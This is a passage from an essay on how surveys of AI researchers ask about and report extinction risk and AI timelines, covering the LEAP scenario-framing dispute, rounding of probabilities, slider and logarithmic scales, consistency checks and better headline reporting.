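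Grace defended the focus on extinction by saying that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider it a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. According to AI Impacts' FAQ, the survey asked half of the respondents about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before it mentioned extinction. Comparing their later answers with the other half's would show whether thinking about everyday risks first makes people more or less worried about extinction.

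Dietterich's broader objection is that most respondents probably don't carry out a careful risk analysis, and that nobody asks them to justify their numbers. The survey takes a median of about 16 minutes to complete, so he is very likely right. Better wording might make these quick judgements more consistent, but it wouldn't turn them into careful analysis.

### LEAP's three scenarios

A similar argument broke out in November 2025 over a LEAP question. Panelists read descriptions of three scenarios, "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert predicted 28% for "slow", 49% for "moderate" and 23% for "rapid".

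In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard objected that the survey had no scenario in which AI progress more or less stopped. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours and write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard thought this was already close to artificial general intelligence. Without a lower option, panelists might treat the slow scenario as the least that could happen and adjust upwards from there.

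A LEAP report author replied, in a personal capacity, that the phrase "best matching" addressed this, because slow would still be the closest of the three scenarios if progress stopped altogether. The author said that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and that other LEAP questions allowed for much less progress. Some people, the author added, had the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

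The slow scenario now looks less ambitious. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of the scenario has arrived about four years early. This doesn't show whether the list of scenarios affected the panel's answers, because panelists could have anchored on the list and still chosen sensible scenarios by luck.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers were reassuring. He said that if panelists had thought the slow scenario required a lot of progress, they would have expected more than 28% of the panel to choose it. Bouchard replied that any result could be defended this way. If 95% had gone to the slow scenario, someone could have said that panelists had obviously seen past the framing. Bouchard is right that one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. Asking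 a second group the same question with a fourth option, "less progress than any of these", would have helped to measure the effect.

Bouchard also objected to the institute's reporting of these percentages as probabilities, which it later corrected. Suppose two experts each work out the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid":

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 10% | 25% |
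| Share choosing "rapid" if it is | 95% | 80% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 15% | 4% |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% |

Expert A gets 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, and Expert B gets 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%. Both answer 23%, even though B thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as A does.

The institute asked indirectly because nobody can say objectively whether progress has been "rapid", but it can survey the panel in 2030 and reward whoever best predicted the panel's answers. The report's author at first defended calling the results probabilities, provided the report added the words "best matching". By December 2, after more criticism from Bouchard and a forum user called titotal, the institute had gone further and corrected the wording in both the report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

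The new wording matches the question, but some panelists may not have answered it as written. One said in the discussion that they had misunderstood what the percentages meant. If others entered their own probability of rapid progress, the 23% is an average of answers to two different questions, and correcting the report can't separate them.

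## Better questions and better reporting

The simplest fix for heaping would be to ask researchers for more exact numbers, but this would help only if they could estimate that precisely. Someone who answers 5% with no reason to prefer it to 4% or 6% can't give a more informative answer just because they are asked for a more exact one.

### Whether finer numbers carry information

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested the value of exact numbers on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

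Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much the Brier scores worsened. With three equal categories, for example, forecasts of 70% and 99% both become 83.3%. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score, so higher numbers mean a bigger loss of accuracy.

| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, in teams | Superforecasters |
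|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 31% | 15% | 49% | 562% |
| Three categories | 12% | 6% | 18% | 236% |
| Seven equal categories | 2% | 0.5% | 3% | 40% |
| Seven unequal categories used by US intelligence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 6% |

The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their original scores were so good. A forecast of 2% for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding it to 25%, the midpoint of the lower half of the scale, raises the score to 0.0625, which is 156 times worse. The superforecasters' median loss when their forecasts were rounded to two categories was smaller but still large, at 142%.

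The last two rows are the most relevant to AI risk. The lowest intelligence category covers chances of up to 5%, and the lowest of the seven equal categories covers 0% to 14%. Superforecasters lost far less accuracy with the intelligence categories, which are narrow at both ends, so much of their useful precision was near 0% and 100%. More than half of AI researchers' answers about extinction fall within the lowest of the seven equal categories.

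However, this precision was mostly limited to the best forecasters. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only the forecasts in that lowest category, superforecasters' scores became 86% worse on average. Scores for forecasters as a whole became only 3% worse on average, and on the median question, rounding slightly improved them.

All of these scales are coarser than the answers in an AI survey, where multiples of 10 alone give people 11 values to choose from. The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 categories, so rounding to the nearest 5 or 10 in the middle of the scale probably loses very little useful information in an AI survey.

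One-off answers about distant events may lack even that much precision. The tournament forecasters answered an average of 76 days before a question closed, could revise their answers, and had each made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Most AI researchers answer once, about something decades away. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having "slow accuracy feedback", which makes it hard to learn whether your 5% should have been 2%. Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped at every time horizon they studied, but acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about forecasts over several years.

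Friedman and colleagues found that an hour of training in probability helped people make more usefully precise forecasts. People with more education or better numeracy didn't make more usefully precise forecasts once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

Long-range forecasts can contain some information. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. But that doesn't show how finely forecasters can usefully divide the probability scale. Superforecasters' advantage also may not carry over to existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate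 overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

### Marking a line instead of typing

A survey can get rid of most round numbers by replacing the text box with a line to click on. Honda, Kagawa and Shirasuna (2022), in *On the round number bias and wisdom of crowds*, had 1,805 people in Japan estimate quantities such as the number of dots in a picture or the height of Mont Blanc. In the dots experiment, people who typed their answers gave multiples of 100 on an average of 5.5 of the nine questions, while those who marked a line did so on about one or fewer.

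The line didn't make individual estimates consistently more accurate. It helped when Honda and colleagues averaged the answers of very small groups, but the advantage disappeared in larger ones. Since AI surveys have hundreds of answers to most questions, a line probably wouldn't improve their averages much. It might help the median, which couldn't stay at 5% if answers were spread between 5% and 10%.

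Some evidence also favours having respondents mark a line to answer probability questions. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned Dutch survey respondents to type a percentage, mark a line, or mark a line with a magnifier that appeared when they clicked. Both kinds of line produced fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% than typing did. Where the formats differed in how well answers matched respondents' health behaviour and outcomes, the lines seemed slightly better.

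But slider answers can form a smooth distribution even when people still think in round numbers. *Touching beliefs*, a study of touchscreen surveys, points out that someone who means 50% might accidentally stop a slider at 49%. An analyst would then mistake the slip for a precise belief. Slips matter most for small risks, because a slip of one millimetre on a ten-centimetre line turns 1% into 2%. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* raises a similar concern about giving answers close to 1% on a phone. For extinction questions, an ordinary slider could easily be worse than a text box.

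### Asking what the round number means

A more direct approach is to let people type an answer such as 5%, then ask whether they mean exactly that or a range and, if a range, what its two ends are. The analyst would no longer have to infer a rounding interval from the person's other answers.

Giustinelli (2022), in *Precise or imprecise probabilities?*, asked follow-up questions in a study of late-onset dementia and long-term care. People who had rounded or approximated at first tended to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones, compared with their follow-up answers. If AI researchers do the same, those who answer 5% will more often believe the probability is below 5% than above it.

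Giustinelli treats the second answer as the person's true belief, but someone who had never thought about a range could invent one because the survey asked for it. Still, we would learn much more about that person's uncertainty from "somewhere between 1% and 20%" than from "5%".

The follow-up adds as many as three questions for every number, so it would be impractical after every timing answer. AI Impacts could limit it to the main risk question. A less demanding version would ask whether the person's estimate is above or below a few thresholds, as the Health and Retirement Study does when people won't state their exact income. But the thresholds would themselves act as anchors.

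### Scales for small risks

A "1 in X" scale lets a researcher answer 1 in 3,000 without counting zeros after a decimal point. But the public's estimates fell sharply when Karger and colleagues combined this scale with examples of rare events. The scale is also easy to misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second is more likely, because 700 is bigger. A respondent who wants to raise an estimate could make the same mistake and type a larger X.

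The same guide suggests presenting a statistic in several formats at once. A survey could do this by displaying "1 in 20" as soon as someone types 5%. This would take the respondent almost no time, and anyone who meant "extremely unlikely" could notice that 5% is higher than they intended.

Another option is a logarithmic scale, on which each step makes the event ten times less likely. *The Improbability Scale* proposes:

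> improbability = −log₁₀(*p*)

A 10% chance scores 1, a 1% chance scores 2, and being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4. The public's two median estimates for extinction from any cause, 5% and 1 in 15 million, would score 1.3 and 7.2. The scale gives tiny risks as much room as large ones, but higher scores mean less likely events, which can confuse people in the same way as "1 in X".

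Plain labels such as "1 in 100" would avoid that confusion, but the scale would still influence people who have no number in mind. The midpoint is 1 in 10,000 on a logarithmic line from certainty to 1 in 100 million, but 50% on a percentage line. A respondent who clicks near the middle to say "I don't know" would therefore give very different estimates of the risk on the two scales.

Existing tests don't show which scale to choose. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments* found that people gave reliable answers with numerical probabilities, pie diagrams and odds alike. *The Impact of Frequency Formats on the Measurement of Subjective Probability* found that frequencies reduced bias in judgements of rare events when people had base rates (figures for how often such events happen), but nobody has a base rate for human extinction caused by AI.

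### Comparing AI with known risks

A survey could ask whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number. A series of such comparisons would narrow a person's belief to a range. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggested testing this approach. They also planned to check whether good forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether these forecasters judge such probabilities accurately in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. The institute doesn't seem to have published the results.

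This is a problem because Tversky and Kahneman produced anchoring in almost exactly the same way with their wheel of fortune. Unlike a number from the wheel, the chance of being struck by lightning is a real probability, but it provides no information about AI.

Randomising the first comparison would show how much it matters. One group could start with lightning and another with rolling a five on a die. If the second group's estimates were much higher, we would know that the starting point had affected the estimates.

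Stan Pinsent, a reader of the institute's proposal, suggested asking first for an order of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100", and then for a more precise estimate. An advantage is that people wouldn't need to know anything about lightning. But if four of the five ranges were below 10%, people who start by giving each range the same probability would be pulled towards low estimates.

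### Catching contradictions as people answer

Some errors are much easier to fix while the respondent is still taking the survey. Grace and colleagues threw out 555 answers in 2023 because the probabilities fell over time. If someone enters 50%, 30% and 20% for successive dates, the survey could immediately show a message explaining that HLMI can't be less likely to have arrived by a later date. This would recover early forecasts that researchers now have to discard.

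A check for probabilities that fall over time wouldn't catch someone who types 20, 30 and 50 as the chances for three separate periods, because those numbers rise. The survey could restate this person's last answer as "You think there is a 50% chance that HLMI still won't exist in 40 years". A respondent who meant the three numbers to add up to 100% would probably see the mistake.

The same approach could help with risk. Pinsent's example was a forecaster who puts the extinction risk from biology at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8%, and might not have noticed that this makes natural pandemics 80% of the biological risk. In the AI Impacts survey, the average probability of extinction or disempowerment was higher than that of an "extremely bad" outcome. A researcher who answered 15% to the first question and 5% to the second could see both answers side by side and either correct one or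 explain why both are right. If many respondents explained that they regard disempowerment as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad", that would explain why the averages differ.

The warning adds a few seconds to the survey and causes some irritation. Some respondents may change whichever number makes the warning go away, so the survey should save the first answers too. The first answers would also keep the results comparable with earlier rounds.

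### Both timing formats for the same person

AI Impacts can't tell from its data whether individual researchers would stand by the gap between the answers the two timing formats produce, because each person answers in only one. Zhu and colleagues had the same people answer the same questions both ways, but several surveys apart. An AI survey could ask for both answers in one sitting and have people resolve any conflict between them.

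Suppose a researcher is asked in how many years HLMI will have a 50% chance of existing and answers 20, then a few questions later gives it a 30% chance within 20 years. The survey would show both answers and ask which is closer to what the researcher thinks, or whether they'd prefer a third. If most people kept the first answer, that would be a good reason to give the fixed-probabilities format more weight. The case for the current equal weighting would be stronger if most chose something in between.

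People who remember their first answer may convert it into the other format, which would hide the conflict between the two. AI Impacts should randomise the order of the formats and put other questions between them. It would also need to report first answers separately, since only those are comparable with the 2023 survey's. Even respondents who fully reconcile their answers could still expect HLMI far too early or too late.

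### Getting more out of the existing answers

AI Impacts could improve its reporting without running a new survey. It has already published the anonymised data and could easily add a histogram of the typed answers to each question. The bars should be one percentage point wide, because with ten-point bars a reader couldn't tell a heap at exactly 10% from answers spread between 10% and 19%.

For any threshold it quotes, AI Impacts should give the share of respondents who answered exactly that number, as well as the shares above and below it. Readers could then see how much the result differs between "at least 10%" and "more than 10%".

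Researchers could also report the share of answers above a threshold that hardly anyone gives as an answer. For the general extinction question in 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, and no more than 50% can have answered above the median of 5%. So between 47% and 50% answered above 7.5%, and changing "above" to "at least" would make almost no difference. This threshold also suits people who round to the nearest 5, since their "10%" means at least 7.5%. It works less well for people who round to the nearest 10, since their "10%" could mean as little as 5%. An unusual threshold can look cherry-picked, so researchers should choose it before they see the results and use it in every round.

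Rounding intervals can also bound averages. In the invented survey of 100 people used earlier to show how medians get stuck, the median was 5% and the mean was 11.8%. Suppose that everyone who answered 5% or more had rounded to the nearest 5, and everyone else to the nearest 1. If they all rounded up as far as possible, the true mean would be about 10.1%, and if they all rounded down as far as possible, it would be about 13.6%. The true median could be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. The mean has much tighter bounds relative to its size, which is a good reason to publish it alongside the median.

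Respondents don't all round the same way, and most AI surveys ask for too few percentages to work out how each person rounds. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest that researchers could then draw on what is known about how rounding varies with characteristics such as education. A simpler solution is to calculate the bounds twice, once assuming that people round to the nearest 5 and once assuming that they round to the nearest 10.

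For timelines, survey reports should give the results from each question format next to the combined date. Showing the spread of individual forecasts matters even more, and is the change Adamczewski is most confident about. Adamczewski also says that the dates in the suggested summary, 2048 and 2103, could be rounded to 2050 and 2100 "without losing anything of value". Rounding is sensible because an exact year makes the forecast look more precise than it is.

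### A headline rewritten

A typical headline from the 2023 survey is:

> AI researchers see a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2047.

With the same data, it could be:

> When asked for dates, AI researchers give combined forecasts with a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2040. Asking for probabilities instead moves that year to about 2057. Individual answers to the question about dates mostly range from 2030 to 2073.

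The last two dates are the 15th and 85th percentiles of the typed answers, so 70% of those answers fall between them. The new sentence is too long for a newspaper headline, but "around 2040 or 2057, depending on how you ask" would fit in most articles. An article with room for another sentence should add that the question about occupations gave 2116.

### Changing the survey without losing the trend

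Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and a longer questionnaire could lower that further. AI Impacts can limit the length by giving each new question to a random subset of respondents, as it already does with most of its questions. However, comparisons between small groups can detect only large effects. If about half of each group puts the risk at 10% or more, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is about 10 percentage points with 200 people in each and about 5 points with 800.

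Any scale will anchor answers, including a "1 in X" scale with examples of rare events, so the lower estimates it produces shouldn't be treated as the true ones. Randomly assigning respondents to different scales would at least show how much the estimates depend on the scale.

The most serious objection to new wording is that it makes the answers harder to compare with those from earlier years. AI Impacts kept its mistaken 40-year date for this reason. But it could avoid the problem by randomly assigning the old wording to one group and the new wording to another in the same round.

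Suppose that in the first such round, 47% of the old-wording group and 40% of the new-wording group put the risk at 10% or more. Two years later, everyone gets the new wording and the figure is 45%. The fair comparison is with the earlier 40%, because both figures come from the new wording, and it shows that concern has risen by five percentage points. Comparing the 45% with the old wording's 47% would wrongly suggest a fall of two points.

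One round of overlap may not be enough, because the effect of the wording could change as researchers learn more about AI risk. Giving a small group the old wording in every round would show whether the seven-point difference was stable.
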